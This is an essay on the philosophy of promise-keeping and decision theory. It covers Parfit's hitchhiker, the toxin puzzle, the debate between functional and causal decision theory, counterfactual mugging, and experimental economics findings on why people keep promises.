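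Parfit denies this in *Reasons and Persons*, using a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then says he loves his children and begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that his actions under its influence are irrational, even if they are useful.

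On Parfit's view, the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, if she can, even though paying once she is in town will be irrational. Comparing her to the drugged man isn't entirely fair, because he has stopped reasoning altogether, whereas she can explain that she is paying because she gave her word.

Threats are a close parallel to promises. Someone known to carry out her threats, however much it harms her, can make other people give in, so it may be rational to acquire that disposition. Suppose she has acquired it and somebody defies her. Carrying out the threat would ruin them both and gain her nothing. Few people would call it rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition. Anyone who argues that keeping a promise is rational because it is rational to be disposed to keep promises has to explain why the same argument doesn't work for threats, or else accept it for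 both.

A traveller who believes Parfit's theory and always does what she thinks is rational can get out of the desert only if she stops believing it. Parfit accepts that this could happen but denies that it would make the theory false, because a useful belief can still be wrong. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the earth is flat would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. Defenders of policy reasoning reply, in effect, that a theory of how to choose is supposed to be useful in a way that a theory about the shape of the earth isn't.

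### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) separates the disposition from the act more sharply. In the version that Greene quotes, an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind.

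It is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do. This is a problem for the obvious plan of intending to drink the toxin, collecting the money and then pouring the toxin away, because you already know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same trouble deciding to pay.

Greene thinks the puzzle presents no special problem for straightforward maximisers. If you could choose before midnight whether to have the intention to drink, you should choose to have it, then drop it after midnight. He contrasts this with a version in which the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that you will drink. There, someone who would pour the toxin away is likely to lose the million because of what she would choose. The philosopher Edward McClennen noticed that if you arranged at midnight for something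 to force you to drink, you would satisfy the predictor but might not satisfy Kavka's billionaire, because you wouldn't necessarily intend to drink.

Greene is right that the two billionaires reward different things, but he makes Kavka's version sound easier than it is. A straightforward maximiser who knows how she will reason tomorrow can't form the intention tonight unless somebody gives her a pill that produces it. A person who treats her own decisions as binding can form it, because she really would drink the toxin. She gets a million dollars and a day's illness, while the straightforward maximiser gets neither. So it seems worth being a person who sticks to her decisions, even when nobody is predicting what she will do.

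Yet it is hard to believe that she has a good reason to drink when the time comes. The money is in the bank, nobody is relying on her, and she hasn't promised anyone anything. If sticking to a decision is irrational here, the defender of honour has to explain why the hitchhiker's case is different. Greene answers that the driver's help depended on predicting what the hitchhiker would actually do. He adds that toxin puzzles are imaginary, because other people usually care about what we will do rather than what we intend, and have no reliable way to detect an intention alone.

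### Resolutions and plans

McClennen's answer, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is resolute choice. A resolute chooser works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve even if another act then looks better. Greene compares this to the chooser dropping an anchor when she recognises the best plan. The hitchhiker drops her anchor in the desert, and in town she still judges paying as she did there.

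Greene objects that this helps only people who know beforehand that someone will predict their choice. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the predictor after the boxes are ready, so she has had no chance to make a resolution and takes both boxes. McClennen suggests in a footnote that one might also ask what she would have resolved if she had considered the matter, but he doesn't develop the idea.

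The objection has little force against promises, because someone who sincerely promises to do something thereby resolves to do it. Resolute choice describes honour better than policy reasoning does in this respect, since an honourable person feels bound by what she said, while a policy reasoner follows the plan that would have been best beforehand, whether or not she ever thought of it.

But why should a resolution still count once the reasons for it have gone? People sometimes cling to plans that no longer make sense, and this is usually a fault. Gauthier suggested a limit in a 1994 article, *Assure and Threaten*, which revised his earlier view. Roughly, he came to think that it is rational to carry out a plan only if one can expect to do better by continuing with it than one would have done by never adopting it. This gives him an answer to Parfit's problem about threats:

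- The hitchhiker who pays is $1,000 poorer than she might be, but she is much better off than if she had never made the promise. She should pay.
- The person who drinks the toxin has a million dollars and a day's illness, where she would otherwise have had neither. She should drink.
- The person whose threat has failed would be worse off for carrying it out than if she had never made it. She should let it go.

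The revised view also releases people from some promises, such as the one Critch's Joe made never to leave Kate. If he turns out to be miserable, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so Gauthier's test no longer supports keeping it. But Kate wanted the promise for exactly this case. An honourable Joe would still feel bound, and a Joe who followed policy reasoning would also stay, because his original calculation already included the chance of misery.

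The Foole could also ask why a traveller who has already reached town should compare paying with never having promised. She can't undo the promise or the rescue now. Gauthier wants her to count a benefit that she will keep whether or not she pays, and the Foole refuses to count it.

Greene restates Gauthier's idea as the rule that one should perform an act if the best plan at some earlier time included it. He points out that the rule is incomplete until someone specifies the earlier time. Before the driver makes her forecast, the traveller's best plan includes paying, but a moment later it doesn't. Greene's solution, which he calls inceptive maximisation, is to judge plans from the beginning. This is very close to policy reasoning. He distinguishes inceptive maximisation from Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory of judging plans by the agent's initial beliefs. Greene argues that ignoring what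 one has learned since isn't the same as judging from an earlier time, and that predictors cause trouble because of when they act.

### Judging a theory by how its followers do

Greene mainly argues that agents who reason from the present moment do badly for no good reason. He begins by correcting the usual description of the cases. Parfit's driver detects what the traveller believes, and Gauthier's farmers detect each other's dispositions. In a case from John Broome, a wolf detects a shepherd's intentions. The shepherd is leading his flock through a narrow pass and would gladly give up his juiciest lamb to get the rest through safely. But the wolf can tell that the shepherd won't hand over the lamb once the flock is safe, so it attacks, and half the sheep die or scatter.

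According to Greene, all three cases depend on whether the other side can predict the act. A driver might see that a traveller sincerely believes he will pay, and still drive on because she expects him to change his mind.

In a standard defence of CDT, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, argued that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so rational people can't be blamed for being poor. Greene replies that the predictor's rewards don't depend on whether anyone is rational. Suppose a CDT traveller would suffer terrible guilt if she cheated the driver. Paying is then rational by her own theory, so she will pay, and the driver will rescue her. If the same traveller were likely to keep the money through a lapse of reason, the driver would probably leave her behind.

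Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a different defence, arguing that such people suffer because they can't bind themselves in advance. Greene answers that they suffer because of what they would choose in town. A traveller who could charm any driver would also get a lift, but nobody concludes that the others suffer for their lack of charm.

One of his examples involves only one person. A runner who can't face her usual four laps promises herself that she will do only three. She knows that after three laps a fourth will seem like a good idea, and if she expects to give in, she will stay at home and get no exercise. She would be better off if she could trust herself to stop at three.

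Greene concludes that rational decisions are those that reliably bring about what the agent values, given what she believes. He models this on reliabilism, the view that good ways of forming beliefs are those that tend to produce true ones. Most decision theorists start instead from principles that seem compelling in themselves, and accept that following them will sometimes leave the agent worse off. Greene expects people to gradually abandon such principles, because those who follow them keep getting worse results.

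Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT in much the same way. They say they would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed it, and would find it strange to have to hide the "correct" theory's textbooks from her. They also point out that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind if they can. Finally, they argue that someone who knew the transparent boxes were coming would bind herself to leave the $1,000, and that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave as though one had.

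The argument from commitments is the weakest of these. Schwarz grants that an ideally rational agent would bind herself if she could. But he describes a person who has bound herself as a kind of automaton, who makes no decision when the time comes and only carries out her earlier plan. Her case therefore does not settle what someone still free to choose should do.

The comparison of results is harder to dismiss, but the test has to be fair. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every problem, since a predictor could reward people who always pick the alphabetically first option. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely.

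Schwarz doubts that any such test is neutral. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in a closed box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and leaves it empty for everyone else. What people choose in the present problem doesn't affect what the demon puts in the box, so everyone takes both boxes. People who would take only one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. He sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, because in both problems a demon favours people with a certain disposition.

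The two problems do seem to differ, because the demon in the original responds to how people would behave in that same problem, while in the Revenge she responds to how they would behave in another one. But Schwarz made a deeper objection in his 2018 essay *On Functional Decision Theory*. A defender of CDT will say that even the original problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. The problem counts as fair only if one accepts something like FDT's idea of dependence.

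A reader of Schwarz's post on the Revenge replied that people trust each other all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. This is a good answer for promises. A few people, such as a swindler looking for a dishonest accountant, do prefer promise-breakers, but most people who rely on a promise want it kept. Schwarz answered that the case for FDT may rest on too simple a picture of what people want, since real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing.

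The essay also questions what counts as doing better. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, a single payment of one dollar would keep it quiet, and you are certain nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do much better, but people who would refuse may do better over their whole lives.

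Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing a selfish agent for a world like ours might choose FDT on the second kind of comparison. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent who was too proud to give in, or who cared about other people. In a later comment, Schwarz proposes judging theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and says that selfish CDT agents generally do better on this measure. He admits he can't prove it is the right measure.

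He also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make someone's whole life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he should have children, and he ends up miserable. A defender could reply that a family with a different policy would probably have died out before him. But that reply counts existing at all as part of success, and it is strange for a man who already exists to try to secure his own existence.

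William MacAskill argued in a 2019 critique of functional decision theory that an act can be wrong even if the type of agent who performs it prospers.

### Two meanings of "rational"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "rational" in two senses. Parfit, Schwarz and MacAskill call a choice irrational if the person could have done better in her situation, while Greene, Yudkowsky and Soares call a choice rational if it comes from a way of choosing that serves people well overall. Both groups can agree that a traveller in the desert should hope to be someone who pays, and that once in town she would have another $1,000 if she didn't. One could therefore call her payment irrational in the first sense and rational in the second.

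This doesn't settle what she should do at the cash machine, where she has only one decision to make. To justify paying by the success of people like her, she needs a reason to follow a successful way of choosing even when she knows it will cost her money. Gauthier needed this step, and Parfit rejected it. She could justify keeping the money only if she had a reason to ignore everything she can no longer affect. Most people would grant her that principle without argument, but Greene thinks we should distrust its intuitive appeal because people who follow it predictably do worse.

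Honour can be worth having on either view. But a selfish traveller who pays because she gave her word acts rationally only if the success of a way of choosing justifies the particular choice. On Parfit's view, her honour saved her life in the desert, but paying the $1,000 in town is a mistake unless keeping her word is itself one of the things she wants.

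## What do experiments show about why people keep promises, and whether others can tell?

For a selfish policy reasoner, the case for keeping a promise depends on how well other people can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers. Experimenters have measured how well people do this, and have also studied promises where it made no difference because everyone who promised got the benefit.

### Promises that nobody enforced

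Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, offered online workers in the United States a choice of bonus. In their first study, a worker could take 5 cents, or take 15 cents and promise to give 5 back at the end of the survey. After some unrelated tasks, the experimenters reminded the workers who had promised of their promise, told them that nothing bad would happen whatever they chose, and asked how much they wanted to return.

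About 95% of the promisers returned at least 5 cents. In a comparison group, workers who took the 15 cents heard only that they could return some of it if they liked, and 33% returned at least 5 cents. The experimenters asked a third group to return 5 cents without using the word "promise", and 74% did.

Differences in who chose the larger bonus explain little of the gap. Workers who disliked being bound could have taken the 5 cents instead, which might have left mostly honest people among the promisers. But 84% of the group that had to type "I promise" took the larger bonus, and about 80% of the whole group took it and kept their word. Only about 31% of the whole comparison group took the larger bonus and returned 5 cents.

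Raising the stakes made little difference. Among workers who understood the task, 98% kept a promise to return 10 cents out of 20, and 89% kept a promise to return $1 out of $2. These are still tiny sums, and people might behave differently if keeping a promise cost them a month's wages.

The workers may also have worried that the experimenters would refuse them future work. A third study, with 1,001 workers, addressed this by giving half of them an excuse to return nothing. Workers in that half silently picked a digit, saw a random one on the screen, and were told to return nothing if the two matched, so only they could know whether returning nothing was cheating. The excuse reduced repayment by about as much as one would expect if only workers with a real match used it. Across the whole study, 73% of promisers paid, against 34% of those who had promised nothing. The 73% is well below the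 earlier figures, perhaps because workers in this study weren't reminded of their promise, though the study differed in other ways too.

When asked why they had paid, about 70% of the promisers in the first study mentioned an obligation or the agreement they had made. Workers who paid back less than 5 cents reported more negative feelings afterwards. So many people keep promises that nobody enforces, at least when doing so costs little, and they describe their motive much as an honourable person would.

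### Guilt, or a liking for keeping one's word

People may keep promises because they dislike breaking their word as such, or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. A promise usually makes the other person count on it, so both explanations predict that promising to do something makes people more likely to do it.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) argued for the second explanation, which they call guilt aversion. They had pairs of people in California play a game once. The first player could end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust the second. A trusted second player could either keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling paid the second player $10 whatever the result, and paid the first player $12 unless the die came up 1, which paid the first player nothing. A first player who trusted the second and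 got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second had kept the $14 or rolled a 1.

The theory makes a definite prediction. Let $\tau$ be how likely the second player thinks the first player considers a roll. A roll is worth $10 on average to the first player, so a second player who keeps the money believes that she disappoints the first by $10\tau$ dollars. If each dollar of disappointment causes her guilt worth $\gamma$ dollars, she rolls when

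$$14 - 10\gamma\tau < 10$$

which means when $\gamma\tau$ is greater than 0.4. A person whose $\gamma$ is 0.5 will roll only if she thinks the other player puts the chance of a roll above 80%. By making a promise, she raises that expectation and gives herself a reason to keep it.

Without messages, 44% of second players chose to roll, compared with 67% when they could first send a written message. When only the first players could write, 39% rolled, so communication alone didn't raise the rate. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which ending the game gave each player $7. Over the two versions in which second players could write, 79% of those who promised to roll did, compared with 33% of those who didn't promise. In every version, second players who rolled gave higher average guesses of how strongly first players expected them to roll than second players who kept the money. With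 messages and the $5 option, the average guesses were 73% and 45%.

Being watched doesn't seem to explain these results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a replication that used a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out participants' concern about what an outsider would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

The link between guesses and behaviour is weaker evidence for guilt, because a person who already means to roll may assume that others expect it of her. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, therefore tried to separate the effect of the promise from that of the expectation. He had 192 students in Jena exchange short messages in pairs, and most promised to roll. The computer then chose one member of each pair to decide between keeping €14 and rolling, for the same payoffs as before but in euros. It gave half of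 these deciders a new partner from another pair. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from the original one, but the partners didn't know they had been switched.

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, and 52% with a new partner who had received no promise. Partners who had received a promise expected much the same whether or not the switch had happened, and the deciders' estimates of those expectations hardly differed between the first two cases. If deciders only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should therefore have treated both kinds of partner alike. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises as such.

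This was the best evidence for honour in the narrow sense until Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, got a different result with 226 students in Rome. They added Vanberg's partner switch to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where the first player decides whether to trust and only the second can send a message. Promisers rolled 74% of the time with their original partner, 70% with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, and 59% with a new partner who had received none. The first two figures don't differ significantly and the third is significantly lower than both, as guilt aversion predicts.

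Di Bartolomeo and his co-authors suggest that the two experiments studied different kinds of promise. Vanberg's students could answer each other and so make a deal ("I'll roll if you will"), and people may feel bound by a deal whatever the other side expects. A one-sided promise may work mainly by raising the other person's expectations. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. Their tests also compare only eight session averages, so they could have missed an effect of having made the promise oneself.

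People seem to expect Vanberg's pattern from each other. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues repeated his game with another 192 students but announced the chance of a switch beforehand. Recipients who had received a promise put the likelihood of a roll at 74% on average when a switch was unlikely, and at 55% when it was likely. They evidently thought a stranger would feel less bound by someone else's promise.

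Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what recipients expected while keeping the promise the same. Their 280 students also played a trust game with messages. After the recipient had decided to trust, a random draw set the chance that the promiser would be able to pay anything at either five in six or one in six. Both players learned this chance, so recipients expected little when it was one in six. Promisers said what they would give under each chance if they turned out to be able to pay.

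People who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average when the recipient could expect a lot and $6.48 when the recipient could expect little, a small but statistically significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer found no significant difference among people who had made no promise. They suggest that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations. Each promiser answered for both cases, which may have encouraged some to give different answers, but Ederer and Stremitzer report that another team got similar results with different people in each case.

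Both motives are probably real, and their strength seems to depend on the setting and the person. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly under half of their subjects weren't affected by this kind of guilt. The difference between the motives matters for the claim about honour, because a person moved only by guilt at disappointing others would feel free to break a promise that nobody expected her to keep.

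A recent preprint, *Self-Enforcing Commitment*, proposes a third explanation: people keep promises by default, and breaking one takes mental effort that leaves them less able to do whatever comes next. In an experiment with 514 British adults, people who had promised to return money to a partner knew that they would take a memory test afterwards, with a bonus of either $1 or $20. The $20 group broke fewer promises, with odds of breaking one 0.62 times those of the $1 group. For example, if 30% of the $1 group had broken their promises, about 21% of the $20 group would have.

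The result fits the theory, but people who expect to earn $20 may also care less about the small sum they could gain by cheating. If the theory is right, the effort of breaking a promise is an effect of the act, like a damaged reputation, so even a CDT agent would count it.

### Can other people tell?

A selfish person does better by keeping a promise when $c/B < 1 - b/k$. Here $c/B$ is the share of the benefit that keeping the promise uses up, $k$ is the chance that others trust someone who keeps promises, and $b$ is the chance that they trust someone who breaks them.

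We can estimate $k$ and $b$ for people who made a promise from Charness and Dufwenberg's results. In the two versions with messages from second players, 38 promisers chose to roll and first players trusted 30 of them, so $k$ is 0.79. Another 10 promisers chose to keep the money and first players trusted 8 of them, so $b$ is 0.80. These rates are almost the same, which suggests that first players couldn't tell which promisers meant to keep their word.

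Rolling cost a second player $4. In the $5 version, being trusted was worth $9 to someone who meant to cheat, so rolling used up 44% of the benefit. Rolling would have been a good policy only if first players had trusted breakers less than about 44% of the time. Ten breakers are far too few for a precise estimate of $b$, but the observed 80% is far above that threshold. Promising was clearly worthwhile, since first players trusted 79% of those who promised and 37% of those who didn't. On these figures, a selfish second player did best by promising to roll and then keeping the money.

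These players had only a few written words to go on, and people who meet do somewhat better. In an experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), people talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by failing to cooperate. They predicted each other's choices better than chance. Later replications, taken together, support the finding. This is the best reason to think that real people can predict each other in the way the hitchhiker story requires.

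The advantage can be slight, though. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven, in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), showed people recordings of a television game in which players decided whether to share a prize. On average, observers rated players who went on to share as 7 percentage points more likely to share than players who didn't. They also correctly expected women to share more often. That expectation makes observers more accurate, but it gives no particular woman a reason to share, because they would expect it of her whatever she decided. A player's own policy must therefore account for less than the full 7 points.

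Research on lie detection has found similar results. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis covered about 24,000 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If people trust whoever they believe, $k$ is 0.61 and $b$ is 0.53.

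The table shows what these measurements imply. The television study gives only a difference, so its row is based on the assumption that observers would trust a breaker half the time.

| Who is judging | $k$ | $b$ | Keeping is the better policy if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First players reading a written promise (Charness and Dufwenberg) | 0.79 | 0.80 | nothing |
| Observers of the television game | 0.57 | 0.50 | 12% of the benefit |
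| An average judge of lies | 0.61 | 0.53 | 13% of the benefit |

The hitchhiker should still pay even if the driver is only an average judge of lies. The same is true of some everyday promises. A woman who borrows a friend's car to move house, and promises to fill the tank, might save $200 on a van. The fuel would cost her $20, or 10% of what she saves.

Exchanges of similar favours usually fail. Suppose a woman's neighbour feeds her cat for a week, which saves her $150 at a cattery, and she has promised to do the same for him later, which would be $40 worth of trouble. Keeping the promise would take away 27% of her benefit, yet most people would feel bound to keep it.

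None of these figures applies exactly to ordinary promises. Most lies in the laboratory concern facts or opinions, and liars who get caught face few consequences. Friends may also predict each other much more accurately than strangers can, though partly by relying on reputation.

People also misjudge promisers as a group. Woike and Kanngiesser paid 397 other workers to guess the results of their first study. Those asked about the typed promise guessed on average that 58% of promisers had paid, when 95% had. Those asked about the comparison group guessed 30%, close to the true 33%. So they greatly underestimated how much a promise raises the rate of payment. Such pessimism probably makes people miss some good bargains. It doesn't by itself change whether keeping one's word is the better policy, because if it lowers $k$ and $b$ in the same proportion, $b/k$ stays the same.

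### Does the feeling weaken when nobody could have predicted it?

If people's sense of honour follows reasoning about which general policy is best to have, they should feel less bound by a promise when the other party would have trusted them just as much if they were the kind of person who breaks promises.

Woike and Kanngiesser's online workers were in that position. Everyone who clicked or typed the promise got the larger bonus, so $k$ and $b$ were both 1, and a selfish policy reasoner would have kept the money. Between 61% and 98% of promisers, depending on the study and the condition, paid anyway. No single worker's policy could noticeably affect whether researchers kept making such offers, so the prospect that they would stop if everybody cheated gave a selfish worker little reason to pay. A better explanation is that honour is a habit people learn from dealings in which others can read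 them, and they carry it into a setting where it no longer benefits them. Honour would then be a useful shortcut, but one that people follow without regard to whether others can read them, which is what justifies it.

These results can't show whether the feeling weakens, because Woike and Kanngiesser didn't compare these workers with people whose benefit depended on a forecast. The partner-switching experiments come closer to that comparison. In the Rome experiment, a first player who ended up with a new partner had decided to trust after reading someone else's message, so nothing about the new partner could have influenced that decision. Policy reasoning gives a selfish promiser no reason to roll for this first player, yet promisers rolled almost as often as they did for the person who had read their own message.

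In Vanberg's experiment the switch did reduce rolling, and policy reasoning could explain the direction of the change. Either member of a pair might have become the decider, so a student had some reason to be someone her partner would want to roll for. A new partner had never read her messages and couldn't have judged her. But rolling cost the decider €4, and a partner's roll would have been worth €10 on average, so rolling was the better policy for a selfish student only if it made her partner at least 40 percentage points more likely to roll for her. It is hard to believe that four short messages revealed so much. A simpler explanation is that she had made a promise to her original partner but not to the new one. The switch changed both whether she had promised her partner anything and whether that partner could have predicted her.

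Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment avoids this problem, but it doesn't vary predictability. The recipients decided to trust before anyone knew the chance of payment. In both cases, the recipient got three dollars for each dollar the promiser gave up, so a selfish policy reasoner who wanted to earn that trust had no reason to be more generous in one case than the other. The extra 60 cents seems to come from guilt about a larger disappointment.

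None of these experiments varies only how well the recipient could predict the promiser. An experimenter could do this by having some recipients decide whether to trust the promiser after watching a video of them, and letting a coin toss decide for the other recipients. The promisers would know which method applied, and the experimenter would tell all recipients the same average rate of promise-keeping to keep their expectations equal. If honour depends on being predictable, fewer people should keep their promises when the coin decides. If people keep promises out of guilt about disappointing others or a plain dislike of breaking their word, the method should make no difference.

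## Does the sense of honour extend to bargains that nobody made?

In the experiments, the people who kept their word had made a promise, and making it had usually gained them something. Policy reasoning can favour handing over money even when nobody offered a deal and the payer has gained nothing. If honour approximates policy reasoning in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, people should feel some pull towards paying in these cases too.

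### A bet offered after the toss

Vladimir Nesov described the best-known case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009. A predictor called Omega, whose honesty nobody doubts, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks a woman for $100, explaining that on heads it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Apart from the $100 she would lose, paying changes nothing in the actual world.

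Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega needn't even be a good predictor. If it would have rewarded a payer with probability $k$ and a refuser with probability $b$, paying is the better policy whenever $k-b$ is more than 0.01. But by the time Omega asks, the coin has landed. If she pays, she will be $100 poorer and get nothing for it.

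According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. If Omega kept coming back, a CDT agent would also have a reason to pay, since paying now would improve her chances of the $10,000 next time. In another version, set in ancient Greece, a traveller meets either a beggar or a god every day, and the god rewards the sort of traveller who gives to beggars. Giving seems much less strange there, but only because the traveller can expect to meet the god eventually, whereas Nesov's case has a single toss.

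In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the decision theorist Abram Demski distinguishes cases where following the best policy benefits the person who follows it, in the situation she is actually in, from cases where it benefits a version of her who saw something different. LessWrong's topic page *Counterfactual Mugging* puts Parfit's hitchhiker in the first group and the mugging in the second. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, whereas the woman who pays Omega has lost a coin toss and would have benefited from her policy only if she had won.

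If Omega had offered her the bet beforehand and she had accepted, most people would say that she owed the $100 as a matter of honour, even though she had gained nothing. "Debt of honour" is an old name for a gambling loss that no court would enforce. The coin, the payoffs and the conclusion of policy reasoning are the same in both stories, so most people's sense of honour seems to depend on whether she accepted the bet.

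The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that people are not bound by a bargain merely because they would have accepted it if asked earlier. A man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he discovered its value, has no duty to sell it for that price on Wednesday. By the same reasoning, she is not bound merely because she would have accepted if Omega had asked in time. She should also refuse under Gauthier's later test, because someone who pays after tails ends up worse off than if she had never adopted the policy.

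The sum itself also has a problem. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses where its two 0.5s come from. They are the probabilities she would have assigned just before the toss if she had known about Omega and its bet. But somebody thinking that far ahead would have to allow for other strange predictors too. One LessWrong thought experiment adds a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If she has a chance $p$ of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, paying is worth $4,950(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $10,000p$, so paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below about a third. Someone making a promise rarely has this difficulty, since she knows whom she is dealing with and on what terms.

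*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent problem without peculiar beings. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob can't see her face, but he knows how she thinks. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she would show a low card, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy loses her 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say 50%, and she loses 25 cents every time. So a policy reasoner who draws a low card hides it, giving up 25 cents for the sake of a high card that she didn't draw.

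According to the topic page, Scott Garrabrant prefers this game because the mugging feels like a trick, while here the player creates the situation herself to keep a secret. Similarly, a woman might refuse to tell her colleagues whether she is looking for another job, even when she isn't, so that her silence gives nothing away when she is. *Embedded Agency* asks whether humans might be doing something like UDT "if only implicitly", and her habit is a plausible example. But she would probably call it discretion and wouldn't feel that she owed it to anybody. A CDT agent could also have this habit, since her colleagues will ask again.

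### Leong and Demski on why anyone should pay

In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong what could justify paying Omega. He leaned towards paying, but thought the usual arguments for it failed. Someone who refuses can agree that refusing would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. It didn't, so she considers this irrelevant, and hearing it again gives her no reason to change her mind.

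The obvious argument for paying Omega after tails is that the person would have committed herself to paying if she had heard about the bet in time. Leong replies that she didn't hear about it in time. In Newcomb's problem, a person who acts as though she had committed herself to leaving the $1,000 finds that the predictor expected this and that the million is there. Someone facing Omega after tails would rather find that she had made no commitment, and she finds this out by refusing to pay. Yudkowsky had urged people to care about winning rather than any particular ritual of reasoning, and Leong points out that after tails one wins by keeping the $100.

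He then proposed a larger sacrifice. Suppose you are asked to give up a hand, and your willingness to do so would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski answered with a moral case. Someone is willing to risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same for them. As it happens, they are the one in danger, and you can save them from a fatal injury by sacrificing your hand. Demski calls this a good deal because "it could have been your life on the line".

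Leong objected that this wouldn't work on an agent who is selfish towards her counterfactual selves, meaning she doesn't care what would have happened to her in situations that never arose. Demski said he meant a trade rather than an appeal to altruism. You give up your hand here in exchange for your life in a situation that could have arisen but didn't.

Most people would feel that they should help in Demski's case, but it has several features that the mugging lacks. The other person exists, will die without help, and has been counting on you. Two people who trust each other this much have something close to an agreement, even if it is unspoken. In the mugging, only a version of the woman who saw heads could have gained from her willingness to pay, and no such person exists.

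A village where everyone helps to rebuild whichever barn burns down may be a closer parallel. A farmer whose own barn is safe gives up a day's work, worth perhaps $100. If lightning had struck his barn, he would have got $10,000 worth of help, provided his neighbours thought him the sort of man who helps others. Nobody in the village need have promised anything, yet he probably feels he owes the day's work. But he may also feel sorry for his neighbour, and he will want help himself the next time there is a storm. A farmer who dislikes the victim and is leaving the village for good would be a better test of whether people feel bound without a promise.

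Demski also doubted that ordinary people start from Leong's position. He thinks they start from things like duty, honour and consistency, which can partly substitute for updateless reasoning. This is a brief version of the claim about honour, though he makes it in passing and offers no evidence. Leong replied that people who already reason this way don't need persuading, and that he wanted an argument for everybody else.

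Leong's remarks about ordinary people are hard to reconcile. He first guessed that most would say one should pay, because a 50% chance of $10,000 for $100 is an amazing deal. He later assumed that the average person starts by considering only the world she is in. Both could be true if people judge the bet before they fully realise it has already been lost, but then we could learn little about honour from their answers.

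Demski then argued that people who also count the outcome that didn't happen do better on average. Leong called this circular, because the average includes the world in which the coin landed heads, and they were disagreeing about whether that world should count. Demski replied that anyone who says only tails matters, because the coin landed tails, has also assumed an answer. Leong admitted that he had no argument from first principles for his starting point and had taken it as the default.

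This looks like a draw, but Demski said his main reason didn't depend on the moral case. People think in advance about how to make decisions so that they will decide better later. A good method is therefore one they can endorse at that stage, when the coin could still land either way. From that standpoint, paying is best. It would be odd to think you should go to the grocery even if it turns out to be closed, and then go home on finding it closed. Demski thinks a CDT agent is inconsistent in the same way, since she wants her future self to pay on tails and then refuses when the coin lands tails.

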